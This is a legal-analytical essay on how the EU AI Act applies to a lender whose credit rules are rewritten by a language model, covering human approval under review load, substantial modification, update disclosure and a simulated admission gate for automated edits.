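Such a search is closer to compilation than to learning about customers, but the test cases can still influence the result. Some reinterpretations required the screen to multiply ownership stakes along a chain of companies. In the most severe version, the gate blocked the correct replacement in half of the runs because its fixed error tolerance was too strict. The running program may then differ from what the specification requires. That difference is a failure to implement the rule rather than a result of learning, so it should not be called adaptiveness.

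### Faster code and a moved threshold

Paragraph 45 of the Commission's guidelines concerns systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as models that speed up a weather simulation or help to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission considers that these systems may be excluded even if they adjust themselves automatically, where the adjustments improve computational performance and don't, for example, change the systems' decision-making models "in an intelligent way".

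The lender's program doesn't belong to that group, so the lender can't rely on paragraph 45 directly. A court could still find the distinction useful. Suppose the generator processes a month of logs and finds that the missed-payments rule leads to more refusals than any other. It moves that rule to the top, so the program reaches those refusals sooner. The generator has used operating data, but every applicant gets the same answer as before. This rewrite improves only computational performance, and it isn't a change in lending behaviour under paragraph 22 either.

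Now suppose the generator reads the same month's repayments and moves the approval threshold from 40% to 36%. The program may run no faster, but some applicants who would have got a loan no longer do. The generator has adjusted the decision-making model itself, which paragraph 45 contrasts with better computational performance. The Commission doesn't explain what "in an intelligent way" requires, but choosing a threshold from evidence about who repaid seems to fit that phrase better than using a fixed formula that raises or lowers it by one point each month.

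A rewrite meant only to make code run faster can accidentally change its decisions. If the faster code rounds debt ratios to whole percentages, an applicant at 40.4% passes a 40% limit that the old code would have enforced. The lender can look for such errors by running both programs on stored applications and comparing every answer, though agreement on past cases doesn't prove agreement on all future ones.

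One harmless rewrite doesn't settle version C's status, because recital 12 refers to self-learning *capabilities*. A generator that can move the threshold has that capability even in a month when it only reorders the rules. To use the reasoning in paragraph 45, the lender would have to restrict what can go live, for instance with an admission test that rejects any new program whose answers differ from the old one's. Version C would then only make fixed lending rules run faster, and the lender would have given up the main reason for regenerating them from repayment data.

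## How refresh frequency and human approval affect the answer

Version D, in which the model writes a new program for each applicant, is an AI system on any reading of Article 3(1). A model runs while the lender is deciding the case, takes the application as input and works out how to produce an answer, which is all that even the narrow reading requires. Version C replaces its program only once a month, but a series of small changes can turn it into something very close to version D. This is a separate argument for treating version C as an AI system.

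### From one rewrite a year to one per applicant

Suppose that the generator in version C rewrites the program once a year. The lender switches to monthly rewrites, then to daily and hourly ones, and finally has the generator run before every application. The argument from this limiting case has four steps:

1. Per-request generation is an AI system.
2. A generator that runs before every application amounts to per-request generation.
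3. Making the interval slightly shorter never turns ordinary software into an AI system.
4. Version C is therefore an AI system at every interval, even if its program changes only once a year.

Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap.

Step 2 is not quite right. The generator reads repayment records in version C and the application itself in version D. Even if it rewrote the rules from repayment records before each applicant, they would still be general rules, which would treat the next applicant the same way if nobody rewrote them. To reach version D, the lender must also show the generator the waiting application, which changes what the model reads rather than how often it runs. The series is therefore less smooth than it looks, though this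 probably doesn't help the lender at the far end, where the live system calls a model for every decision.

Repayment data also arrive slowly. A borrower who gets a loan this morning can't miss a payment until next month, so most hourly rewrites would use almost no new data. If the rules still changed from hour to hour, much of the change would come from random variation in the model's answers.

#### Drawing a threshold

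One response is to reject step 3 and say that a threshold must lie somewhere. One extra day of life doesn't make anyone an adult, but the law needs an age of majority and sets one. The Commission similarly set a one-third threshold for retrained models.

A court could also decide the clear cases at either extreme without setting an exact threshold. The Linklaters lawyers who criticised the Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act may have an "elephant" definition, where people recognise an AI system when they see one but can't easily define it.

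The legislators' definition sets no interval between rewrites, so a court would have to invent one. If it chose thirty days, lenders could avoid the law by rewriting their programs every thirty-one days. The interval is also a poor measure of how rewrites affect applicants. A yearly rewrite could replace every lending rule using new data, while an hourly one might only change the order in which the program checks the same rules.

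#### Covering version C at every interval

Another response is to accept the conclusion. Doing so treats similar cases alike and gives lenders no reason to slow their rewrites to escape the Act. It also makes sense from the applicant's side, because someone refused under a limit the generator chose has the same complaint whether the generator chose it this morning or last January.

But the same reasoning applies to intervals longer than a year. If the lender stretches the interval to ten years, and then beyond the life of the program, version C becomes version A. Anyone who thinks version A is ordinary software must reject one of the steps, which brings back the threshold. One could also start from version A as ordinary software, shorten the interval step by step, and "prove" that version D is ordinary software too. Since the same small steps support opposite conclusions, they can't show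 which conclusion is right.

People who accept the wide reading can accept this, because they already regard version A as an AI system if its rules came from data, but the limiting case then adds nothing to their argument. And if every form of version C counted as an AI system, a generator that only turns each new edition of a written policy into code would count too, although it does much the same job as a compiler.

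#### Frequency as the wrong variable

The most convincing response is that the answer depends on whether operating data change the rules without a human decision, not on how often they do so. On this view, a yearly rewrite from repayment data has the same status as a daily one. Version A differs from both because, after installation, its rules change only when people decide to change them. The step from "every ten years" to "never" is therefore a real break in the series, since it removes the standing arrangement that lets data change the rules.

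The European Law Institute's *ELI Webinar on the Definition and Regulation of AI Systems* describes an approach with a similar emphasis, which assesses a system on three factors: how much data or specialist knowledge went into its development, how far it creates know-how during operation, and how indeterminate its outputs are. Version C creates know-how during operation whenever it works out a new limit from repayments, whether it does so yearly or daily. Version D stands out on indeterminacy because it can give identical applicants different answers. The length of the interval is not a factor. All three factors are matters of degree, so the approach would still leave borderline cases. It is a proposal by legal scholars and not part of the Act.

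This response doesn't explain why version D is an AI system, because version D may use no repayment data. The law would also need two separate grounds: that a model runs to decide the case, or that operating data change the rules without a human decision. Needing two grounds is untidy but not a serious objection, since the boundary tests led to much the same pair.

The other weakness is more serious. Whether a rewrite involves a "human decision" still depends on how often the model rewrites the code, because an officer can make a real decision about one rewrite a month but not about one a minute.

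### What approval can change in version B

In version B, the officer's approval could mean that people defined the rules, which is relevant to the exclusion in recital 12. It could also separate the generator from the live program, which is relevant to whether the generator is part of the system.

The argument that approval keeps version B outside the Act rests on comparing the officer to the credit manager who adopted the 36% limit a model suggested. A person who compares a proposed rule with the alternatives and has reasons for adopting it defines that rule, whoever drafted it.

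The argument against applying the exclusion relies on the word "solely" in recital 12. If defining a rule includes working out its content, the generator contributed and the officer was not the sole author, however carefully the officer read the proposal. The dispute therefore depends on whether "defined" means "thought up" or "settled". "Settled" fits the recital better, because if "defined" meant "thought up", a lender that used any learned estimate when setting its policy would lose the exclusion.

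A narrower objection still holds under both meanings, because an officer who signs a change without reading it has neither thought up the rule nor settled it. The signature shows that a person handled the change, but the content came from the generator and the data. Version B would then be legally the same as version C, despite the added approval step.

On the narrow reading, if the officer really decides, the generator is not part of the system, so version B is probably outside the Act even without the exclusion.

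#### Human involvement in the Commission's guidelines

Paragraphs 16 to 20 of the guidelines make it hard for the lender to argue that a person's involvement means the system isn't autonomous and so can't meet the definition.

The European Commission describes a range from systems in which people perform every task by hand to systems that operate with no human involvement. In paragraph 17, it excludes only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement. It says involvement can be direct, such as through manual controls, or indirect, through automated controls that let people delegate or supervise. Under paragraph 18, typing in the inputs doesn't count as full manual involvement if no human controls the output manually or specifies it exactly. In paragraph 20, the Commission accepts any reasonable degree of independence.

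The officer in version B directly controls which program goes live but not any individual loan decision. Once installed, the program accepts or refuses applicants by itself, so it has enough autonomy. The generator does too, because nobody specifies its drafts exactly. In version C, the admission test is a form of indirect control because staff use it to delegate the checking of new programs. The lender therefore can't use either form of human involvement to show a lack of autonomy.

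These paragraphs concern autonomy, which is a separate element of the definition from inference. In paragraph 19, the Commission ties autonomy to how a system interacts with its environment, not to the technique used to build it. The Commission also does not say in these paragraphs that involvement makes a person the author of a rule. An officer's approval can help the lender only in the argument about inference.

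Paragraph 57 is more useful by analogy. In it, the Commission discusses systems that recommend something for people to evaluate, such as a candidate to hire. A recommendation becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. A proposed lending program is similar, because it is a recommendation to the officer in version B but takes effect without an officer in version C. But a system that only makes recommendations can still be an AI system, so human approval doesn't change whether the generator is one. At most, approval keeps the generator separate from the program that decides on loans.

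### A model drafts and a person adopts

The "Model as Author" pattern described by Handschuh and colleagues implements this separation. A draft that passes the checks is only labelled "adoptable", and the program cannot adopt it. Only an expert can adopt the draft, and the expert may edit or refuse it instead.

In their worked example, an expenses policy requires a receipt for claims above 500 francs. The model turns the policy into a rule, and a checker tests the rule on cases that the model can't see. If the rule fails, the model gets the checker's message and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. In all five live runs, the model produced a rule that passed all six hidden cases, three times on the first attempt and twice after one repair. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, because a person had already chosen the 500-franc threshold, whereas the officer in version B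 must judge a threshold that the generator found in data.

Handschuh and colleagues recommend the pattern only where a complete check exists for the faults that matter, people have test cases or can write them first, and someone is available to adopt what passes. They warn that checking becomes the bottleneck as writing gets easier. They also admit that the pattern misses a draft that passes every test case but is wrong in a situation the cases don't cover. For the lender, this might be a faulty rule about seasonal workers when none of the stored applications come from seasonal workers.

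The pattern makes adoption a separate human act, which the write-access test checks for, but it doesn't specify what the person must understand. An officer who adopts everything labelled "adoptable" adds nothing to the checker's result, so a lender could follow the pattern's diagram exactly and still run version C in substance.

### When approval stops being review

To see how frequency affects approval, suppose, with invented numbers, that a larger lender has a program of several thousand lines and each rewrite changes 400 of them. The lender's reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and has 10 hours a week for the job. Each rewrite therefore takes two hours to read, so the reviewer can properly read five a week, or about one every 34 hours.

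| Rewrites | Number per week | Hours needed to read every changed line | Time the reviewer has for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 1 | 2 | 10 hours |
| Daily | 7 | 14 | 86 minutes |
| Hourly | 168 | 336 | Under 4 minutes |

With weekly rewrites, the reviewer has eight hours left to study the effects of a change or ask for alternatives. With daily rewrites, the reviewer can read five of the week's seven rewrites properly, or read all seven 40% faster than they should. With hourly rewrites, the reviewer would have to read about 112 lines a minute to approve everything. The log would still show 168 approvals by a named person, although nobody could have reviewed the changes at that speed.

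In this example, one reviewer can keep up with weekly rewrites but not daily ones. That limit isn't a legal threshold, and it would change with more reviewers or smaller changes to the program. A second reviewer would make daily rewrites manageable, and 34 reviewers could cover hourly ones. A court would therefore need to consider how often the program changes together with how large the changes are and how much time people have to review them.

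#### Showing only the changes that alter outcomes

The lender could reduce the reviewer's work by running the old and new programs on stored applications and showing the reviewer only the rules that change someone's result. Suppose, again with an invented number, that 20 of the 400 changed lines affect a result. The reviewer then needs six minutes per rewrite. Daily rewrites would take 42 minutes a week, easily within the 10 hours available, but hourly rewrites would take 16.8 hours, which is still too many.

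This filter also fits the legal question well because the reviewer can focus on the rules that determine who gets a loan. The other 380 lines might only make the program faster or tidier, and nobody needs to "define" a change that leaves every lending decision the same.

However, the filter only detects changes that affect the stored applications. A new rule about seasonal workers would never reach the reviewer if no stored applicant had seasonal work. The filter can also hide a trend. If the generator lowers the debt limit by a tenth of a percentage point every day, each change affects few stored cases and looks harmless, but the limit falls from 40% to 36% in 40 days. The lender should also compare each proposal with the last version that someone reviewed in full.

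Six minutes is also a low estimate of the work, because the reviewer has to judge each line as well as read it. Reading "refuse if debt payments exceed 36% of income" takes seconds, but deciding whether 36% is a good limit requires looking at the borrowers between 36% and 40%, and that takes as long for a one-line change as for a long one.

### Evidence on review under load

No study in this field measures how credit officers review rewritten lending rules. The closest evidence comes from software companies, where developers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on before someone merges them into the shared code.

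He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues estimate that AI's effect was about 1.46 times.

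The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before.

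The company's usual quality measures hardly reflected this change. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. These figures are treated by He and colleagues as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up, because merge and revert rates miss many defects, outages and problems that appear only later. Once approval becomes more lenient, a high merge rate is also weaker evidence of good code.

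These measures would be even less useful to the lender. When a change visibly breaks a website, someone reverses it, but a lending rule that wrongly refuses freelancers produces no error message, and the lender never learns that they would have repaid. Stable approval and rollback rates are therefore poor evidence that an officer is making real decisions.

The study shows that a company can approve far more changes while its people comment on a smaller share of them. It doesn't show that reviewers failed to read the changes they approved without comment, since someone may read a change and have nothing to add. It also covers only one company, where AI budgets were unlimited and developers chose when to start using the tools. The problem could be worse in Version B, because the credit officer may be the only person who ever looks at the generator's proposal, whereas at the company studied,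 a developer submitted the work and might have understood it.

#### Open-source projects and practitioners

Recorded review is also often missing in public code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though it cautions that maintainers may inspect code without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. It also found that pull requests from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster than those from core members.

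Other results, however, suggest that reviewers don't simply approve AI-written code without checking it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although all five agents' work merged faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The thinning of review at that company therefore looks more like an effect of volume, as the calculation above would predict.

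The form of the proposals may also matter. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), practitioners report that polished code lowers a reviewer's guard, and that nobody can explain the intention behind it because no human author had one. These are opinions, not measurements, but the problem of missing reasons applies directly to lending. An officer who asks an analyst why the limit should be 36% gets the reasons behind the figure, but the reasons a language model gives may not be what produced it.

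Some software companies no longer expect human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that StrongDM, a software firm, tells its coding agents that humans must not review code. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) objects that making people read every line limits output to what they can review. It suggests more checks for high-risk changes, including tests written by people and a review by the code's owner. A lender may find either policy efficient, but if it adopts StrongDM's policy for its lending rules, it can't also claim that its staff defined them.

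### What the lender would have to show

Approval should count as a human decision only if the officer had the time and information to judge the change and could have refused it. The lender can document some of this by recording how long each proposal was open, what the officer saw, and which proposals the officer edited or rejected. These records are not conclusive, because an officer who never rejects anything may be careless or may be receiving very good proposals, and a proposal can be open on a screen without anyone reading it.

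A more direct check is to ask the officer to explain a rewrite they approved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of work and have the responsible people explain it without help from AI. If those people can't, further development of that work stops until they can. The proposal is untested and meant for companies that develop advanced AI, but a lender could use a small version by picking one approved rewrite each month and asking the officer which applicants it affected and why the new limit was better than the old one.

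How much the officer must understand would still be open to dispute. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect people to explain the inner workings of a model, and the lender shouldn't either. The officer needs to understand the rule and its consequences, not how the generator arrived at it. That is realistic when the program is readable and changes monthly. If the lender moves to hourly rewrites with the same officer, it will have to slow the generator down, hire more reviewers or stop claiming that a person decides.

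## When a rewritten program counts as a new system

If the lender's software is an AI system, it is also high-risk because it decides consumer loans, and the lender must complete a conformity assessment before first use. A month later, version B or C has a new program. The lender has to work out whether the first assessment still covers the software or the law treats it as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

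A new assessment every month would be a heavy burden even without outside assessors. Data Protection Report notes that under the Act, providers are meant to do the compliance work throughout development, and that compiling the technical documentation afterwards is harder. A generator can write 200 lines in minutes, which leaves almost no development period for that work.

### The two branches of Article 3(23)

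The Act calls a change that requires a new assessment a "substantial modification". The definition in Article 3(23) concerns changes to an AI system after it has gone on the market or into service, and it has two branches. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes the definition in full.

Under the first branch, a change is a substantial modification only if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and affects the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15, which cover matters such as data quality, logs, human oversight and accuracy. A planned change that affects compliance therefore does not qualify, although the system must still comply afterwards.

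The second branch of Article 3(23) covers a change to the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. If the lender's program was meant for salaried employees and a rewrite extends it to students, the purpose has changed. The article's grammar leaves some doubt about whether planning such a change in advance excuses it. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) assume in *Update Opacity* that it doesn't. A lender that expects to serve students later can avoid the problem by including them in the original purpose and testing the program on them before release.

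It is also unclear what it means to "affect" compliance. A more sensible test is whether the evidence behind the first assessment still holds for the changed system. If "affect" meant making the system unlawful, only unlawful changes would need a new assessment, and no provider could pass it. Recital 128 supports the evidence test because under it a system should count as new after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture.

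Substantial modification is a concept from product safety law. Ferrario explains that a change to a machine qualifies if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard or increases an existing risk. Nannini and colleagues set out a similar test for software from the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual on EU product rules. An updated product counts as new if the update changes its functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate, the update also changes the hazard or increases the risk, and someone then supplies the changed product or puts it into service. They think this test fits AI agents badly because an agent can change continuously, with no identifiable update. The test fits versions B and C better, since each monthly program has an installation date and code that the lender can compare with the previous month's.

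The officer's approval in version B makes no difference here, because the lender would still need a new assessment for a change that nobody planned in the initial one.

The European Commission's *Article 96* reproduces the provision requiring guidelines on substantial modification, and EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them. Until the guidelines appear, the lender has to work from the definition, the recital and Article 43(4).

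### Changes that the provider describes in advance

Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 repeats this rule. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of periodic retraining for which the provider has defined the permitted updates and the expected shifts in performance.

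A lender might write in its documentation that a language model will improve the rules every month. It would then have foreseen changes without determining what they will be. The lender could instead write that the debt limit may move between 34% and 42%, by at most one point a month, and only if the new program passes a named test. An authority could then compare each rewrite with that description.

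#### Providers that deny their system learns

To avoid the rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4), a lender might argue that its software doesn't learn, since each month's program is fixed or the model's weights never change. But Article 43(4) exempts only systems that continue to learn, so the lender can't easily claim that exemption while making this argument.

The lender can still rely on the definition in Article 3(23). The words "foreseen or planned" apply to every AI system, so a change that the lender planned in the first assessment falls outside the first branch whether or not the system learns. The special exemption for learning systems in Article 43(4) is better read as specifying what planning requires when a system changes itself. An opponent could object that the legislators had no reason to write this exemption if every provider already had one. But if only learning systems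 could benefit from planning, the words "foreseen or planned" would have no effect for any other system.

"Foreseen" is arguably a weaker word than "pre-determined", so a lender that relies on the definition might claim that a general description is enough. That would be strange, because the lender would face a lower standard for the same monthly rewrites just by denying that they involve learning. A cautious lender would meet the stricter standard, which would satisfy both provisions without having to settle whether version C learns.

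The definition is more useful to a lender whose generator only turns new editions of a written policy into code. Such a system isn't adaptive, so Article 43(4) doesn't cover it. The lender could state in its first assessment that parliament may change the statutory cap on debt payments and that the generator will update the code to match.

#### New code for every applicant

Version D writes a separate program for each application. It is better to treat these programs as outputs of a system made up of the model, its instructions and its checks. If each program counted as a change to the system, the lender might need a conformity assessment for every applicant. The system changes when the lender rewrites the instructions or the supplier replaces the model.

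In version C, each program stays in place for a month and decides applications that the generator never receives. It is therefore a working part of the system, and replacing it changes the system. A lender might argue similarly that the monthly programs are only outputs of the generator, but the argument is less convincing here.

### Three rewrites

Suppose that the lender's documentation doesn't mention future changes at all. The generator then produces three rewrites of different kinds.

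The first is a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing its results. The generator merges twelve rules into four, and every applicant gets the same answer as before, so the purpose and accuracy are unchanged. Compliance may still be affected if, for example, the old program logged which of the twelve rules refused an applicant and the new one logs only the refusal. The lender must therefore check the new code's logs, documentation and security as well as its answers.

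The lender can at least prove that the answers are identical, because its program has few inputs. Suppose the rules use only the debt ratio (from 0 to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points), up to 12 missed payments and up to 120 months in the current job. That makes about 1.6 million possible applicants (1,001 × 13 × 121), and a computer can run both programs on all of them. Testing every possible applicant gives stronger evidence than comparing the programs on stored applications.

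In the second rewrite, the debt limit moves from 40% to 36%. The program still decides consumer loans, so its purpose is the same, but the documented accuracy figures and any tests for unfair treatment are based on the old limit. If applicants between 36% and 40% are mostly young, the old tests don't show how the new program treats young people. An unplanned change like this is probably a substantial modification, unless the lender can show that the results remain within the levels it declared. If the lender had planned for limits from 34% to 42% and tested the program across that range, it would not need a new assessment.

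The third rewrite adds the applicant's postcode as an input. Ferrario and Hatherley list new data sources among the changes that matter for Article 10, on data governance. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity or nationality, and tests of the earlier versions could not have detected this because those versions didn't use postcodes. This rewrite needs a new assessment even if it predicts defaults better. The lender could have avoided the new assessment by listing postcode as a possible input and testing its effects before release, but it can't do this for every column in its database.

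The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to whether the program counts as a new system. The refactoring might replace all 200 lines, while the new debt limit replaces a single number.

### A program with none of its original lines

After two years of monthly rewrites, version C may contain no line from the program that the lender first assessed. Philosophers call this problem the Ship of Theseus, after a ship whose owners replace every plank over time. If a thing stays the same only while it keeps the same parts, the lender now has a different system.

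Ferrario rejects that view for AI systems. He builds on a theory by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify artefacts by what people designed them to do and by the social and technical norms around them. On his criteria, an AI system remains the same between two dates if three things are the same on both:

1. its function, meaning what its makers designed it to do;
2. its trustworthiness profile, meaning the requirements that define proper functioning in its intended use, such as accuracy, fairness and human oversight;
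3. its trustworthiness level, a summary of how well it meets those requirements.

The level moves in steps, so a small fluctuation has no effect unless it crosses a boundary. Ferrario and Hatherley give a toy example in which accuracy is the only requirement and the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.92 leaves the system at the top level, while a fall from 0.91 to 0.89 moves it down one level.

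Under this test, Version C is the same system even with none of the original lines, as long as it still decides the same consumer loans, the lender holds it to the same requirements, and it still meets them at the same level. But changing one digit to raise the limit from 40% to 90% could make the program a new system, because it would approve almost everyone and its accuracy would fall sharply.

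Ferrario argues that the Act already works broadly like this. The conformity assessment fixes the purpose and the requirements, monitoring after release tracks whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification marks the point where a new system begins. The parallel is close for versions B and C but fails for version A. Suppose interest rates rise and borrowers at 38% begin to default. Version A's accuracy falls by a whole level, so on Ferrario's criteria it is no longer the same system, although its code is the same. Under Article 3(23) there has been no substantial modification, because nobody has changed the system. The lender must still monitor the system and correct it if it no longer complies.

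If Ferrario's criteria are taken literally, a program that rises from the middle level to the top also stops being the same system. A lender that made its rules fairer might then need a new assessment, which would be odd. Ferrario mostly discusses reassessment when levels decline, and it would be reasonable to limit the criterion to those cases.

Combining the requirements into one level is a more serious problem, because Articles 8 to 15 are separate legal requirements. Ferrario compares the combined level to a car's safety rating, which condenses many tests into a few stars, and suggests that a temporary decline in one respect could be tolerable if the others stay high. But a lender can't make up for missing logs with more accurate predictions, so it would need a minimum for each requirement as well as an overall level. The lender would also choose the boundaries itself, and could set them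 so wide that no rewrite ever crossed one. Ferrario answers that providers should have to declare and justify these choices in a standard format.

#### Copies that grow apart

Ferrario also asks when two systems that exist at the same time count as the same system. He finds no test for this in the Act for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Suppose a vendor sells a self-updating loan engine to twelve lenders. The copies start out identical, but each copy's generator reads only its own lender's repayments, and after a year all twelve programs are different. If an authority finds that one of them discriminates, it must decide whether its order to correct the fault also covers the other eleven.

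Under Ferrario's criteria, the copies are the same system if their function, profile and current level match. The authority could then extend a finding to copies with different code, but only after measuring each one, and a shared average could hide the fault the authority was looking for. It may be more useful to ask whether the same generator, instructions and admission test could have produced the fault in all twelve copies.

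### Changes that nobody has measured

A provider can apply Article 3(23) only if it can tell that the system has changed and what the change did. Nannini and colleagues argue that this is often impossible with agents, which may accumulate memories or find new ways to combine their tools. A provider that doesn't record the agent's state can't distinguish ordinary random variation from a lasting shift in behaviour. Substantial modification then becomes "unmeasurable by design", and they conclude that providers can't lawfully put high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026, before the legislators postponed the high-risk duties, so their conclusion will matter mainly from December 2027.

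They recommend that the provider regularly snapshot the agent's tools, memory and policies, and continuously compare its behaviour with the results of the conformity assessment. Automatic alerts should trigger a reassessment when the difference exceeds a set limit, and the provider should have a written procedure for deciding whether a change falls under Article 3(23).

Version C is much easier to track than the agents they have in mind, because the full set of live rules can be saved as a 200-line text file. As with the officer's review, the lender should compare each program with the last one that had a full assessment, not just with the previous month's, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed.

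Drift is harder to measure in version D because no standing program exists. The lender could give the system the same 1,000 stored applications several times on one day in March and again in June. Suppose that repeated runs on the same day disagree on 2% of the applications, but the March and June runs disagree on 9%. Random variation can't plausibly explain the whole difference, so the model or its instructions have probably changed. The argument by Nannini and colleagues is therefore best taken as a reason to keep records and run such tests, but it doesn't show that Article 3(23) is unusable for code that a model writes.

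### Permitted changes that staff can't explain

A rewrite can stay within the lender's plans and still confuse the people who use the program. Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't explain why the current version gives a different output than an earlier one did for the same input. If a rewrite lowers the limit from 40% to 36%, and that is within the planned range, the lender needs no new assessment. But a branch employee who expects an applicant at 38% to get a loan may be unable to explain the refusal.

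The main example is a system that helps doctors decide whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After the hospitals upgrade their scanners, the provider retrains the model and adjusts its decision threshold. Overall performance improves slightly and the system remains within its assessed limits, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. If a doctor who doesn't know this misjudges a case, the provider can show that the system complied and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor about the change.

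Announcing every update would overwhelm users, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold:

disclose the update if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here m(t₀) is the set of measurements at release, m(tᵢ) is the same set after update i, Δ measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest difference that can go unannounced. A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose the lender approved 62% of all applicants and 48% of freelancers at release, and 3.0% of its borrowers defaulted. After the third rewrite, the figures are 60%, 41% and 2.9%. The differences are 2, 7 and 0.1 points, which add up to 9.1. If ε is 5, the lender must tell its staff, and can explain that the change mainly affects freelancers. Because the rule compares each version with the one at release, small monthly changes can also trigger it once they accumulate.

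The lender would have to choose the measurements and their weights carefully, because in this example a doubling of defaults from 3% to 6% would add only three points and trigger no disclosure by itself. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the rule on a real system. The rule is useful because it separates two decisions that Article 3(23) could lead a lender to confuse: whether a change needs a new assessment, and whether the people who rely on the system need to know about it.

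### An admission test in a simulated credit pipeline

A plan for future rewrites must specify which changes the generator may propose and which of those may go live. Akhtyamov specified both for his simulated compliance screen, then measured what the admission test let through.

The screen receives alerts about customers whose owners may pose a risk, and flags or clears each alert. An alert contains one of five kinds of name match, such as bad press or political office, and an ownership chain of one to three layers. At first, the screen should flag an alert if the kind of match counts and the owner holds at least 25% of the first company in the chain.

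Each run has 23,000 alerts, and the rule changes after 70% of them. In one group of runs, the 25% threshold rises. In another, some kinds of match no longer count. In the third, the threshold applies to the owner's effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along the ownership chain. Someone who owns 60% of a company that owns 40% of the customer has an effective stake of 24%, so the old rule flags that person and the new one doesn't. Akhtyamov simulated each group at three levels of severity, with ten random starting points at each level, for a total of 90 runs.

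Software picks edits at random from a short list of permitted ones. When the screen flags too many people, a small edit can remove one kind of match or raise the threshold by 5 to 25 percentage points, in steps of five. When it misses people, a small edit can add a kind of match or lower the threshold by 5, 10 or 15 points. If small edits fail three times in a row for the same kind of error, the system may replace the whole ownership check with another from a library of two, at one of seven thresholds.

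#### The admission rule

Every proposed edit must pass two conditions on stored cases. Let b be the number of cases that the running screen gets wrong and the edited screen gets right, c the number for which the reverse is true, and n the number of cases where the error in question could occur. The edit reduces that error by

g = (b − c) / n

and the variance of this estimate is

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

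The first condition is that g − 1.96√v > 0, which means the improvement must be large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The second is that the edited screen may get wrong at most 0.5% of the cases that the running screen gets right, a limit called the tolerance. Each entry in the gate's log contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can remove or reorder entries unnoticed.

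The gate needs both conditions, as one rejected edit shows. After the rule switched to effective stakes, the screen was flagging too many owners with a formal designation, the most serious kind of match. The software proposed an edit that ignored designations altogether. Among 4,561 stored cases that the screen should have cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and added 4. So g was 283 / 4,561, or 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 6.9), and the edit passed the first condition.

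The edit failed the second test. It would have turned 864 of the running screen's 6,696 correct answers wrong, or 12.9%, when the tolerance allowed only 33. In those 864 cases, the edited screen would have cleared designated owners with large stakes. A thousand alerts later, after a total of 25 rejections, the software proposed the effective-stake check that the new rule required. The gate admitted this edit, which cut false alarms by 26.3 points and turned only 21 correct answers wrong.

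#### Results of the 90 runs

Akhtyamov compared the gate with the weaker check on recent visible errors and tested the full gate on stored cases that still had their old answers.

| Admission test | Edits proposed | Edits admitted | Harmful edits admitted | Runs that ended with over 10% of flags missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gate, stored cases with new answers | 7,449 | 144 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker check on visible errors | 5,353 | 550 | 309 | 49 |
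| Full gate, stored cases with old answers | 8,490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the edits that passed the weaker check were harmful. In the runs where a moderate number of match types stopped counting, the screen ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. It raised false alarms as rarely as a perfectly updated screen, so a lender that watched only false alarms would have thought the repair had worked. The weaker check did much better when the threshold had risen, because making the screen less strict was then the right repair.

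The zero in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Akhtyamov counted an edit as harmful if it increased errors on a second set of stored cases, but he had split one stream into two sets by alternating cases and applied the same rule to both. As he acknowledges, an edit that passes on one set will nearly always pass on the other. The final 15% of the alerts, which arrived after the rule change, are a better test. On those, the gated screen matched the perfectly updated one in eight of the nine combinations of rule change and severity.

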